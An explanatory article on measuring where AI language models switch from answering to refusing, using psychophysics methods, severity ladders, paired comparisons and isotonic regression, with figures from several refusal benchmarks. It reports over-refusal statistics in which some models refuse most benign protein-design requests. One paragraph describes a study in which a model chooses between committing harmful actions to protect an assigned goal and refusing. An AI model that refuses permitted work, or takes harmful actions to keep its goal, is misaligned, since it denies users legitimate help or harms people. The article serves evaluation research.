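# Measuring where an AI model switches from answering to refusing

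## What is a refusal threshold, and why not just count refusals?

A refusal is a reply in which an AI language model declines to do what a user has asked. Developers train models to refuse requests that could help someone cause harm, and some also run separate filters that catch such requests. But most sensitive subjects have no clear border between harmless and harmful requests. A model may readily explain why people distrust some kind of institution, hesitate to write a one-sided attack on it, and decline to write that everyone who works there is a criminal. The model's refusal threshold for a series of requests like this is the point where it switches from answering to refusing.

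If the threshold is too far toward the severe end, the model helps with requests it should refuse, and if it is too far toward the mild end, the model over-refuses, meaning it turns down requests it should answer. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user asking how to kill a Python process. Killing a process is an ordinary way to stop a program, but the question shares the word "kill" and most of its phrasing with requests that a cautious model has learned to reject.

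Researchers in psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive, have long measured switching points like this. An experimenter shows a person a light at several brightnesses, asks each time whether they saw it, and works out the brightness at which the answer changes from "no" to "yes". The same procedures apply, at least in principle, to a language model, with severity in place of brightness and refusal in place of seeing.

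### The refusal curve

An evaluator first needs a severity ladder, which is a series of requests on one subject, ordered from mild to severe. Each request is a rung. (Whether severity can really be put on a scale is a separate, hard question.) In one trial, the evaluator sends one rung to the model and labels the reply as answered or refused. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer a rung on one trial and refuse it on the next. Each rung therefore has a probability of refusal, and the refusal curve plots that probability against severity. Psychophysicists call the equivalent curve for human observers a psychometric function.

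A model's refusal rate may rise along a curve instead of jumping at a single cutoff. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (Zhang, 2025) considers people who must say yes or no to a graded case, such as a lender judging a loan. With full information they would apply a cutoff. When it takes effort to tell neighbouring cases apart, their best rule is an S-shaped curve, in which the probability of "yes" changes fastest in the middle and flattens at both ends. The theory is about agents who must work to get information, and a language model may not behave this way, but refusals do seem to rise with severity in at least one graded test. *RefusalBench* (2025) tests whether models decline questions that the documents supplied to them cannot properly support. Refusals rose in every model as the defect grew from low to medium to high. The step from low to medium alone added 47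 percentage points on average, so with only three levels the test missed the shape of most of the curve.

The standard equation for such a curve has four parameters:

P(refuse at x) = g + (1 − g − l) · F(k(x − t))

Here x is the severity of the request and F is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. A common choice is the logistic function, F(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which equals one half at z = 0. Govindasamy, Tuten and colleagues (2026), in *Repeatability of Foveal Sensitivity Measured Using Adaptive Optics Microperimetry*, fitted this form to people's reports of seeing faint spots of light.

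- **t, the threshold**, sets where the curve lies. If a new version of a model starts refusing one rung earlier and nothing else changes, t falls by 1.
- **k, the slope**, sets how abruptly the model switches. With k = 1 per rung, refusal probability needs about 4.4 rungs to climb from 10% to 90% (leaving lapses aside). With k = 4 it needs 1.1 rungs, and the model behaves almost as if it followed a fixed rule.
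- **g, the lapse rate at the mild end**, is the share of refusals that remains however mild the request becomes. A model that declines 3% of even the blandest questions about a subject, perhaps because a filter reacts to a name, has g = 0.03.
- **l, the lapse rate at the severe end**, is the share of answers that remains however severe the request becomes. A model that complies with one in fifty of the most extreme requests has l = 0.02.

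Lapses are hard to measure. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* restricts the term to errors on the flat ends of the curve, because a mistake on the easiest item tested may only mean that the range of items was too narrow. Similarly, a refusal on rung 1 may only mean that the ladder starts too high. Govindasamy and colleagues capped g at 5% and l at 1% when fitting, because their data were not always enough to determine these values.

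"Threshold" can also refer to different points on the curve. At x = t the curve is halfway between its two flat ends, at (1 + g − l)/2, which equals 50% only when the two lapse rates are equal. With g = 0.10, l = 0.02 and a slope of 1, the model refuses 54% of the time at t, and the curve crosses 50% about 0.2 rungs earlier. Researchers also choose different levels. *Spectral-temporal processing of naturalistic sounds in monkeys and humans* uses the midpoint between the flat ends, whereas Govindasamy and colleagues used the 78% point of the curve with lapses removed. With a slope of 1 and no lapses, that 78% point is 1.27 rungs above the 50% point, so two evaluators could report quite different thresholds from identical replies. From here on, "threshold" means the 50% point unless another level is given.

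An invented example makes the numbers concrete. Take a ladder of 16 rungs, each asking for a firmer accusation against one class of institutions. Rung 1 asks for a neutral summary of common complaints; rung 16 asks for a text that states as plain fact that all of them are corrupt. Suppose that the model's refusal curve is logistic, with threshold 9.3, slope 1 per rung and no lapses. It then refuses as follows:

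| Rung | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of refusal | 4% | 9% | 21% | 43% | 67% | 85% | 94% | 98% |

These figures are made up, so we know in advance that the threshold is 9.3 and can check any method of finding it against that value.

### What a refusal rate leaves out

Safety evaluations mostly report a refusal rate, the share of prompts in a set that the model declined. This rate is the average height of the refusal curve over the severities in the set, so it can change with the choice of prompts even when the model stays the same. The invented model refuses 45% of prompts when they are spread equally over all 16 rungs, under 5% when they come only from rungs 1 to 8, and 85% when they come only from rungs 9 to 16.

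Counting refusals over the full ladder does give the threshold here. The expected number of refusals in one pass is 7.2, and 16.5 − 7.2 = 9.3. But this works only because the rungs are evenly spaced and extend well past the switch on both sides, and because there are no lapses. A model that refused every rung at random 45% of the time would have the same expected count but no threshold.

Published refusal rates for the same model vary with the prompt set. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models on several sets. Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the benign prompts in a set built to look dangerous, 4.22% in a set that pairs safe prompts with similar unsafe ones, and 2.80% in a set of harmless prompts derived from Wikipedia. The paper also found almost no correlation across models (r = −0.032) between refusing benign prompts and producing unsafe content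 on harmful ones. Airavata had high rates of both, refusing 40.70% of benign prompts and giving unsafe replies to 11.70% of harmful ones.

The spread is wider still for Claude Fable 5, though all of the figures can be correct. Its developer, Anthropic, released it in June 2026 with filters that hand some requests to a weaker model, and said at launch that the filters triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw such handovers on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, while another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

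### RefusalBench

The best evidence on this point comes from biology. For *RefusalBench* (unrelated to the 2025 benchmark of the same name), Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 141 prompts about computational protein design, in 47 matched triples. The prompts in a triple share the same task and differ only in the target protein, which is benign, borderline or dual-use (the work could serve both research and harm). The researchers classified the proteins using public databases and official risk lists. They sent every prompt five times to each of 19 models and had a panel of three other models label most of the replies. A separate control set held 15 clearly dangerous prompts that any well-adjusted model should refuse.

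Eight models refused at least 95% of the control prompts. On that test alone they look interchangeable. On the benign prompts, the same eight refused anywhere from 3.0% to 91.5%. Six of them:

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | All three tiers | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 96% |
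| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 75.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 90.9% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 100% |

*RefusalBench*, Applied Scientific Intelligence's live version of the table, later added Claude Opus 4.8 to the group. This brought the group to nine models and left its range unchanged at 3% to 91%.

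If we treat the rows as rough refusal curves, they differ mainly in where the model switches from answering to refusing. Gemini switches somewhere beyond the dual-use tier, Grok near the borderline tier, and Opus 4.6 between the benign and borderline tiers. Kimi's results could mean that its threshold is below anything in the benchmark, or that it has a very high lapse rate at the mild end. Only testing milder prompts could distinguish between these explanations.

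The mix of prompts can reverse a ranking. The benchmark weights its three tiers equally, and with that weighting Opus 4.6 refuses more often than GPT-5.5. If 90% of a laboratory's requests were benign and the rest were split evenly between the other two tiers, the same refusal rates within each tier would give overall refusal rates of about 40% for Opus 4.6 and 59% for GPT-5.5.

Weidener and colleagues propose a better summary, Youden's J, which here is the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on benign prompts. Grok has the highest J, 0.787, but ranks seventh by overall refusals. Like a raw refusal count, J still depends on which prompts are used at each end. Gemini's J rises from 0.132 to 0.922 when the control set replaces the dual-use tier as the dangerous prompts.

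Three tiers also form a crude scale. The benign tier combines tasks with very different refusal rates. The four Claude models together refused 10.1% of benign requests to predict a protein's structure and 100% of benign requests to make a protein more stable. A 33% refusal rate for the tier therefore does not mean that each prompt has a one-in-three chance of being refused. GPT-5.5 refused slightly fewer borderline prompts than benign ones, a pattern that no rising curve can fit.

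### Who needs a threshold

Developers need a refusal threshold to compare model versions, because a higher refusal rate can look like a gain in safety when the model is mostly refusing more benign prompts. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the overall refusal rate rose from 75.0% to 90.9%. The newer version refused 23 more prompts, 21 of them benign, which means the threshold had moved toward the mild end. Dual-use refusals could not rise because they were already at 100%.

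Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the safeguards as a boundary on a scale from clearly benign to clearly harmful, with a deliberate safety margin on the benign side. According to Anthropic, an August update moved the boundary toward the harmful end and reduced biology-related handovers to the weaker model by about 85%. That figure depends on what people were asking, so it doesn't measure how far the boundary moved.

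Auditors outside the company face a further difficulty because they see only the replies. In RefusalBench, 99.8% of Claude's refusals received the same reason label. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that the service applies a few stock refusals by policy, possibly through a filter rather than the model. A threshold measured from outside therefore applies to the whole service a customer uses, including any filter.

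The threshold also matters to users whose requests are refused. In an automated research pipeline, one refused step can stop all the work that follows. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests among models, says his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its safeguard interventions. It would help these users to know how far their own kind of request lies from the threshold, which they can't learn from a company-wide average.

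### Testing every rung

The simplest way to measure a refusal curve is to send every rung many times and count the refusals. Psychophysicists call this the method of constant stimuli. The experimenter chooses a wide range of levels beforehand and doesn't adjust them in response to the replies. Paire, Hillairet de Boisferon and Paeye (2022) explain in *Empirical validation of QUEST+ in PSE and JND estimations* that this method has the advantage of tracing the whole curve. It also lets an evaluator of language models send all the requests at once, each in a fresh conversation.

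The drawback is that this takes many queries. Ten trials on each of 16 rungs make 160 queries for one ladder, one model and one version. Accurate measurements on people often take more trials. *Psychophysical measurements in children* suggests they may need over 100 trials at each of at least five well-placed levels. At 100 trials per rung, all 16 rungs would take 1,600 queries. Govindasamy and colleagues used up to 400 trials per session for a single size of light spot.

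On the invented ladder, where the slope is 1, a trial on a rung with refusal probability P contributes P(1 − P) units of statistical information about the threshold. These contributions add up to almost exactly 1 over the 16 rungs, so n trials per rung give a standard error of about 1/√n rungs, which is 0.32 for 160 queries and 0.10 for 1,600. Rungs 7 to 12 supply 91% of the information. The other ten rungs supply only 9% but take 100 of the 160 queries. Some trials there are still useful, because lapses show up most clearly on those rungs. Adaptive methods try to use those 100 queries closer to the threshold.

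## Can requests be placed on a scale of severity?

An adaptive method concentrates its queries near the threshold by choosing a milder request after a refusal and a more severe one after an answer. This works only if the requests can be ordered so that refusal becomes more likely from mild to severe. A photometer measures the brightness of a light independently of anyone's opinion, but no instrument measures the severity of a request. An evaluator therefore has to order the requests by someone's judgement, and then check whether the model's refusals follow that order.

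### Order and distance

An ordinal scale gives only the order of severity, such as rung 9 being more severe than rung 8. An interval scale also gives distances, so the step from rung 8 to rung 9 adds as much severity as the step from rung 3 to rung 4. Nothing in the way an evaluator writes such requests makes the steps on the invented 16-rung ladder equal, although its whole-number labels make it look like an interval scale. A simple test for any result is to renumber the rungs in the same order (1, 4, 9, 16 instead of 1, 2, 3, 4) and check whether the result still holds.

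The threshold's place among the requests stays the same if the rungs are renumbered in the same order. The invented model's curve still crosses 50% between the requests now on rungs 9 and 10, and a second model that crosses between rungs 12 and 13 still has the higher threshold. The figure 9.3 depends on the numbering, because it gives how far the crossing lies from one request to the next. The size of a shift also depends on it. We can say "the new version moved toward the mild end" from the order alone, but "it moved twice as far as the last one" requires equal steps between rungs, as does averaging several models' thresholds.

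Slopes are even more sensitive to how the rungs are numbered. If two models both have a slope of 1, with thresholds at rungs 5 and 12, squaring the rung numbers makes the first look 2.4 times as steep as the second, even though their replies haven't changed. This happens because squaring stretches the severe end of the scale more than the mild end. The steeper of two curves is certain to stay steeper at the 50% point under any relabelling only if both cross 50% at the same place. This also affects the choice of method, because a procedure that moves one rung at a time uses only the order of the rungs, while one that assumes a logistic curve also relies on the distances between them.

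### Expert levels and scored attributes

The quickest way to build a severity scale is to have someone who knows the subject sort requests into levels. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) contains a five-level scale of requests for help with money, from making a monthly budget to laundering criminal proceeds. The wording stays as similar as possible across levels, so that a change in refusal should reflect the purpose and not the phrasing. Hardly anyone would dispute the two ends, but the order in the middle is less certain. Level 3 is about dodging a bank's reporting rule and level 4 is about hiding income from the tax authority, and a reasonable person could swap them.

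Raters can differ in how harshly they score overall and in how they rank requests by severity. Differences in overall harshness matter little, because they shift the whole scale without changing the order. *StereoTales* (2026) compared how harmful people and language models judged a set of stereotypes to be. Models from Google's Gemini and Gemma families scored them up to about one point lower than people did, while several OpenAI models came close to the human scores. Subtracting each rater's own average removed much of the difference, so much of it was a shift of this kind. Disagreement about order is a more serious problem, because subtracting averages can't correct it. In *SHARP* (2026), pairs of judges agreed only moderately on which prompts were more severe, and their agreement varied with the type of harm.

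One response is to break the judgement into parts. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, describe five parameters developed at the AI security company Irregular. Experts rate each request on ordered categories:

- **Offensive action contribution:** how much of an attack the reply would carry out (four categories, from almost none to near-full automation).
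- **Offensive risk:** how much harm could follow if the user meant harm (five categories, from negligible to catastrophic).
- **Technical complexity:** how much expertise the reply would show (four categories, from non-expert to expert).
- **Defensive benefit:** how much the reply could improve someone's security (four categories).
- **Expected frequency for legitimate users:** how often ordinary defenders ask for such a thing (five categories).

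Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a summary of the framework, reduces each parameter to low, moderate and high.

Linder and colleagues in effect provide a four-request scale for the contribution parameter. The first request is to check a private codebase for syntax errors, and the second is to check it for common security flaws. The third adds a clause asking for code that exploits those flaws, and the fourth adds a clause asking for an attack on outside targets. Each request keeps most of the previous one's wording, which makes the scale about as well controlled as a handwritten one can be.

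The five parameters together, however, do not place all requests on a single scale. They allow 1,600 combinations, and one request is clearly more severe than another only if it is no less severe on any parameter. Many pairs don't meet this condition, because the riskier request can also be more useful to defenders. Linder and colleagues represent a policy as a decision tree and let whoever writes it decide how to weigh the parameters. Their strictest example allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. An evaluator therefore has to either choose weights and publish them, or vary one parameter while holding the other four constant.

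The experts disagreed only slightly in their ratings of contribution, but Linder and colleagues describe the frequency ratings as highly subjective, because each expert drew on the organisations where they had worked. They present the whole framework as a "structured synthesis of expert judgment" rather than as objective measurement.

### Paired comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two requests is worse than to give either one a number. The Bradley–Terry model turns many such choices into a scale. It gives each request i a severity v_i and assumes that

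P(a judge calls i more severe than j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(v_i − v_j)))

Two requests of equal severity split the judges 50–50. A difference of 1 gives 73% agreement, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The fitting procedure looks for the severities that make the observed choices most probable. Only differences enter the formula, so adding 5 to every severity changes nothing, and the scale has no natural zero. (The Rasch model, which places test questions and test takers on one scale, has the same form.)

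The data can also show that the model is wrong. If judges prefer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time, the model predicts that they will prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they choose A over C much less often than that, a single scale does not describe their judgments. This is an advantage over expert levels, which can be assigned to any set of requests, even if no single scale fits them.

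There is some evidence that paired judgements are also more reliable. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work in which scores from paired comparisons measured properties of texts more reliably than experts' direct ratings did. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites a rank correlation of 0.404 for ChatGPT-3.5's paired comparisons of the difficulty of test questions, against 0.183 for its direct ratings.

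The drawback is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of requests. Sixteen requests make 120 pairs, which is manageable, but 300 make 44,850. The same source recommends comparing only a subset of pairs and using a Bradley–Terry fit to place all the requests on a common scale.

Too much agreement among judges is also a problem. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) warns that this kind of scaling suits only differences small enough for observers to vary in their answers. If every judge gives the same answer on every pair, the fitted distances between requests grow without limit, and only the order is meaningful. Judges should therefore mostly compare requests that are close in severity. Even then, the scale is based on disagreement among judges, with one unit defined as the gap at which 73% of them pick the same request.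 This does not establish that a unit represents the same amount of harm, or the same push toward refusal, everywhere on the scale.

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) tested that question in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*. They had one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, compare 18 harmful actions in pairs and choose the more severe one in each. They scored each pair by the probabilities the model gave to the two possible answers, so even lopsided pairs yielded a graded result. A single scale predicted which action the model rated more severe in 98% of the comparisons. They then gave the same model 252 conflicts in which it had to either commit one of the harms to protect an assigned goal or refuse and lose the goal.

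In conflicts held back from the fit, severity alone explained about 30% of the variation in how strongly the model leaned toward harm or refusal. Adding the importance of the goal raised this to 56%. These figures come from one model making forced choices, so they may not carry over to ordinary replies. Still, a model's severity order can be nearly perfect while its refusals follow that order only loosely.

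### Changing one attribute at a time

A more controlled scale changes one feature of a request and keeps the rest fixed. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that differ in this way. In some pairs, one prompt involves a more vulnerable target, or asks for more graphic detail or a wider range of private information. In others, one prompt adds that the user wants to understand a risk in order to avoid it. Each of these edits is expected to change refusal in a particular direction. Another set of pairs changes only the wording and is expected to make no difference. This set is worth copying because any difference in refusal it shows is an effect of phrasing, which can be compared with the effects of the other edits.

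*PowerBench* (2026) applies the same idea to requests that would shift power from one party to another. It raises the scale of the affected party step by step and reports how much refusal changes per level. A slope for one named attribute is easier to interpret than a slope for "severity", although a single figure for the change per level again treats the steps as equal. The models' average refusal rates ran from 1.3% to 35.2%, so some of them would refuse almost nothing at most levels and show no threshold.

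### Gondil's five levels

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) is mainly about whether models can predict their own refusals, but for the study Gondil also sorted 300 requests on ten sensitive topics into five levels of harm. The top level comes from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Gondil sent three wordings of each request to Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.1 405B.

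Refusal was 0.3% at level 3, which Gondil labels "borderline", and 57% at level 4, "likely harmful". The study does not specify which model or models these rates describe. This jump does not establish a sharp switch, because the levels are ordinal and the step from 3 to 4 may be a large increase in severity. The 57% is also an average over 50 requests on ten topics, so, like the tier averages in the biology benchmark, it does not give the chance of refusal for any one request.

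Gondil makes the stronger claim that behaviour clusters at "almost always comply" and "almost always refuse", with sharp transitions between them. At most one request per model had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. If this is right, it would settle the matter, and it would be important for threshold methods, which look for requests that the model refuses half the time.

The design cannot support the claim, because three replies can only give a refusal rate of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and none of these lies in the range that Gondil found empty, between 40% and 60%. A request with a true refusal probability of 50% would get a rate of 1/3 or 2/3 75% of the time, and 0 or 1 the rest of the time. The one exception has a rate of 50%, which three replies cannot produce, but a few requests probably had extra replies, since the study reports 3,754 data points where the design implies 3,600.

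The other counts in the study suggest more uncertainty. Across three wordings of each request, GPT-5.2 gave split replies on 75 of the 300 requests, the two Claude models on 32 to 38, and Llama on 18. If wording made no difference, the three replies to a request would split with a probability of at most 75%, so 75 splits would suggest that GPT-5.2 sometimes answers and sometimes refuses at least 100 of the requests. Wording probably does make some difference, in which case some of the splits come from the change in wording rather than from chance. One reply to each of three wordings can't separate these explanations. Ten replies to the same wording would do better. If a model refused a request half the time, ten replies would place that request in the 40–60% zone about two times in three.

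### A score computed by rule

In all of these ladders, a person or a model decided how severe each request was. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, avoid this by computing the position of each question from a rule. Their test, FLIPACT, describes a physical situation and a tool, and asks whether using the tool is a wise choice. The state of the situation is a whole number v, with 0 as normal. The tool pushes the state in direction d (+1 or −1) by an amount m from 1 to 3. The score is how much closer to normal the tool brings things:

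score = |v| − |v + d·m|

A very dry room has v = −2. A humidifier that adds 2 brings it to 0, for a score of +2. A dehumidifier that removes 3 takes it to −5, for a score of −3. The correct answer is "yes" when the score is above zero. Over 1,880 questions the score takes seven values, and Dong and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the answers of 44 open models, with a slope and a 50% crossing point for each. These are the median shares of "yes" among the 21 models whose crossing point they could pin down well:

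| Score | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered "yes" | 14% | 17% | 13% | 40% | 43% | 52% | 46% |

The share changes in a step, jumping between −1 and 0 and staying roughly flat on either side. No model said "yes" reliably more often at +3 than at +1. The models responded to whether the tool made things worse, and hardly at all to how much good or harm it did. A simple step function predicted held-out answers about as well as the logistic curve, which was reliably better in only 3 of the 21 models.

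This finding may not apply to refusals, because FLIPACT measures willingness to act in harmless physical situations, not refusal of harmful requests. Refusals may well be more graded. The questions also convey the size of the problem only through the words "slightly", "very" and "dangerously". The amounts assigned to the tools are rough, too. Language models supplied them, and when a model from another family repeated the work, it chose the same amount for only 67% of tools. Such errors blur differences in size more than differences in direction.

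The study still shows how fitted thresholds can mislead. In 9 of the 21 models, the share of "yes" answers never reached 50% at any score, even after smoothing. The logistic fit gave a 50% crossing for them anyway, because a logistic curve always has one. The same would happen on a refusal ladder with a model that levels off at 45% refusal, so the raw rates should appear next to the estimate.

Dong and colleagues also ran the relabelling test. They rescored the questions in three ways that kept the order, for example by halving all the negative scores, and refitted every model. The rankings of the models barely changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.98 for slope and 0.995 for crossing point. Comparisons between models on one shared scale, including comparisons of slope, therefore seem fairly safe in practice even when the spacing is arbitrary, but the estimates themselves are not safe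 in the same way.

### Severity is more than one quantity

A ladder can also go wrong by changing two things at once. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) mostly studies how one refusal affects the next reply, but one of its tests keeps the topic of a request and changes what the model has to hand over. Jordan took prompts from public benchmarks, left out the clearly harmful ones, and kept those that a model refused on some tries and answered on others. Most of them asked for something usable, such as instructions, a script or a template. For 265 of these, across six models, the test used a rewritten version that asked for an explanation of the same topic instead. The rewritten request does not get the user the usable content, so the test concerns what models refuse, not a way around the refusal.

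The models answered 263 of the 265 rewritten requests on all four fresh tries. Jordan calculated that they would have answered about 29 on all four tries by luck if rewriting had changed nothing. Counting every disagreement between the two judge models as a refusal lowers the count to 257.

A severity scale can give a rough sense of how large this effect is. A request answered that consistently has a refusal probability of about 0.2%, which is roughly six rungs below the threshold on the invented curve with slope 1. Because of how they were selected, Jordan's originals were near the models' thresholds, so asking for an explanation instead of usable content was equivalent to moving down several rungs on the same topic. The exact amount is uncertain. Rewriting also changes wording and tone, and Jordan notes that the study lacks a control that changes only the wording and not what is requested.

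Linder and colleagues also show two prompts that ask for identical actions and differ only in an opening statement of purpose. Three leading models refused one and carried out the other. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied three open models. For each of 11 categories of harm, they isolated the part of the internal harm signal specific to that category and added it while the model read harmless prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the signal for hate and harassment increased the share of prompts the model judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals on only 1.0%. The signal for illegal activity increased that share by just 5.1 points but caused refusals on 7.1%. A model's judgement of harm can therefore change without a matching change in its tendency to refuse, and the mismatch depends on the category of harm.

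"Severity" covers several quantities: the topic, what the model would produce, the stated purpose, and the scale of the possible harm. A threshold applies to the quantity that the ladder varies. Suppose the mild half of a ladder asks for explanations and the severe half asks for finished texts. It will probably show a sharp threshold in the middle, but the evaluator will have measured the effect of changing the task. The invented ladder has the same problem, since rung 1 asks for a summary and rung 16 for an accusation presented as fact. A better version would ask for one paragraph of the same length and kind on every rung and vary only how firmly it states the charge.

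### Checking that refusal rises

Whatever the method of construction, the evaluator should test the finished ladder before trusting an adaptive procedure on it. The standard tool is isotonic regression, which finds the never-falling curve closest to the observed refusal rates. With observed rate r_i and n_i trials on rung i, it chooses fitted rates f_i to minimise

Σ n_i (r_i − f_i)², subject to f_1 ≤ f_2 ≤ … ≤ f_m

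It uses only the order of the rungs and assumes no S-shape. The calculation is simple enough to do by hand. Go up the ladder, and whenever a rate is lower than the one before it, replace both with their average, weighted by the number of trials. If the new average is lower than the rung below, pool that rung as well. Here is an invented run of ten trials per rung:

| Rung | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
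|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed refusal | 0% | 10% | 30% | 20% | 70% | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| Isotonic fit | 0% | 10% | 25% | 25% | 70% | 85% | 85% | 100% |

The fit pools rungs 8 and 9, and rungs 11 and 12. The curve crosses 50% between rungs 9 and 10, and the crossing stays between those two rungs however the rungs are relabelled.

Isotonic regression fits a curve that never falls to any data, even a ladder in random order, so the fit alone doesn't show that the requests are ordered by severity. The evaluator also needs to measure how far the observed refusal rates lie from the curve. To judge whether that misfit could be due to chance, the evaluator can treat the fitted curve as the truth, simulate the same number of trials many times, and count how often the simulated misfit is at least as large as the real one. In the example, the reversals amount to one refusal each,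 so they are not evidence against the ordering.

This check has little power with few trials. If two rungs have refusal rates near 50% and ten trials each, the difference between their rates has a standard error of 22 percentage points, so only a reversal of about 45 points stands out. With fifty trials each, a reversal of about 20 points does. In the biology benchmark of Weidener and colleagues, GPT-5.5's six-point reversal between the benign and borderline tiers is doubtful, because it is only about 1.3 standard errors if the 235 replies in each tier are treated as independent. An isotonic fit would pool the two tiers at 54.9%. The sensible conclusion is that the benchmark's order did not separate the tiers for this model, not that the model is more likely to answer riskier requests.

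When a reversal is too large to be chance, the first thing to check is the wording. A mild request can contain a word that sets off a filter, as "kill" might in a question about a Python process, and testing a few paraphrases of the request will show whether this happened. If the reversal persists across the paraphrases, the rung may differ from its neighbours in a second attribute, and the evaluator can rewrite it or split the ladder in two. Dropping the rung is also acceptable if the evaluator drops it for every model.

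Reordering the requests by a model's own refusal rates is a bad way to fix the scale. It guarantees that refusal rises along the scale, and it gives each model a different scale, so their thresholds can't be compared. If the order has to change, it should be based on new judgements of severity, or on results from one group of models and then tested on another group.

Some models' refusal rates may still not rise with severity on a ladder where other models' rates do. Such a model has no single threshold on that ladder, but a staircase would return a number anyway, and that number would depend on where the staircase started. It is more informative to report both the mildest rung that the model refuses more than half the time and the most severe rung that it answers more than half the time. When the refusal rate does rise with severity, the refused rung is just above the answered one. The further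 the answered rung is above the refused one, the less well a single threshold describes the model.

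## How much does the reply to one request vary, and what counts as a refusal?

Even when a ladder has its requests in the right order, two trials with the same request can end differently. One reason is sampling, the model's partly random choice of words. The model's arithmetic can also differ slightly between runs. An evaluator may reword the request between trials. And the judge, the person or program that labels each reply, may label similar replies differently. A refusal curve should show how close the model is to an even split between answering and refusing, but arithmetic, wording and labelling can flatten the curve, shift it or make it look more certain than it is.

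### Sampling

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At temperature 1 the model uses these probabilities unchanged, lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens more strongly, and at 0 the model always takes the most likely one.

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often sampling changes a refusal. The study put 876 harmful prompts from two public benchmarks to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures with five random seeds each. A judge model labelled each reply as refused, partial or answered. Over all 20 replies, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label, depending on the model. These are the shares of prompts whose label changed among the five replies at a single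 temperature:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

The models refused these prompts 78.5% to 92.5% of the time, so most of the prompts lie well toward the severe end. Replies near a threshold would vary much more. On the invented 16-rung ladder, five replies to rung 12 (refusal probability 94%) disagree 28% of the time, and five replies to rung 9 (43%) disagree 92% of the time. Variation also depends on the subject of the request. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies shared a label. By that definition, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm.

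For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the majority label 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, 90.3% at temperature 1, and 92.5% with all temperatures pooled. These figures slightly overstate the agreement, because the single reply is itself part of the majority. Larsen recommends taking more replies at higher temperatures, which suits a benchmark that requires one label per prompt. Measuring a threshold requires the refusal probability instead, and a request that the model refuses half the time has no correct majority label. Counting the majority of three replies as one trial also changes the curve, because a refusal probability of P becomes 3P² − 2P³. A rung with a refusal probability of 67% would appear to have one of 75%, and each trial would take three queries.

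Temperature changes the slope. Suppose the outcome depends on one choice between a token that opens a refusal and a token that opens an answer. Temperature T then divides the log-odds of refusal, ln(P/(1 − P)), by T, so a curve with slope k at temperature 1 has slope k/T and the same threshold at temperature T. At temperature 0.3, the invented model's slope of 1 would become 3.3. Real refusals depend on more than one token, so the threshold may move as well. Larsen found the fewest full answers at temperature 1, perhaps because the replies were less coherent. A slope is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports the temperature.

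Larsen acknowledges that results from models of this size don't establish how the strongest models behave. Jordan offers some evidence on larger models. In the screening for Jordan's study of repeated requests, six production models each received four more copies of prompts they had refused once, excluding clearly harmful ones. The share of prompts that received both a refusal and an answer ranged from 1.9% (GPT-5.6 sol) to 15.0% (Gemini 3.1 Pro), so a model that refused once usually kept refusing. But the two judge models often disagreed on the borderline replies, and different reasonable ways of counting those replies put GPT-5.6 sol's share anywhere from 1.1% to 29.1%.

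### Variation at temperature zero

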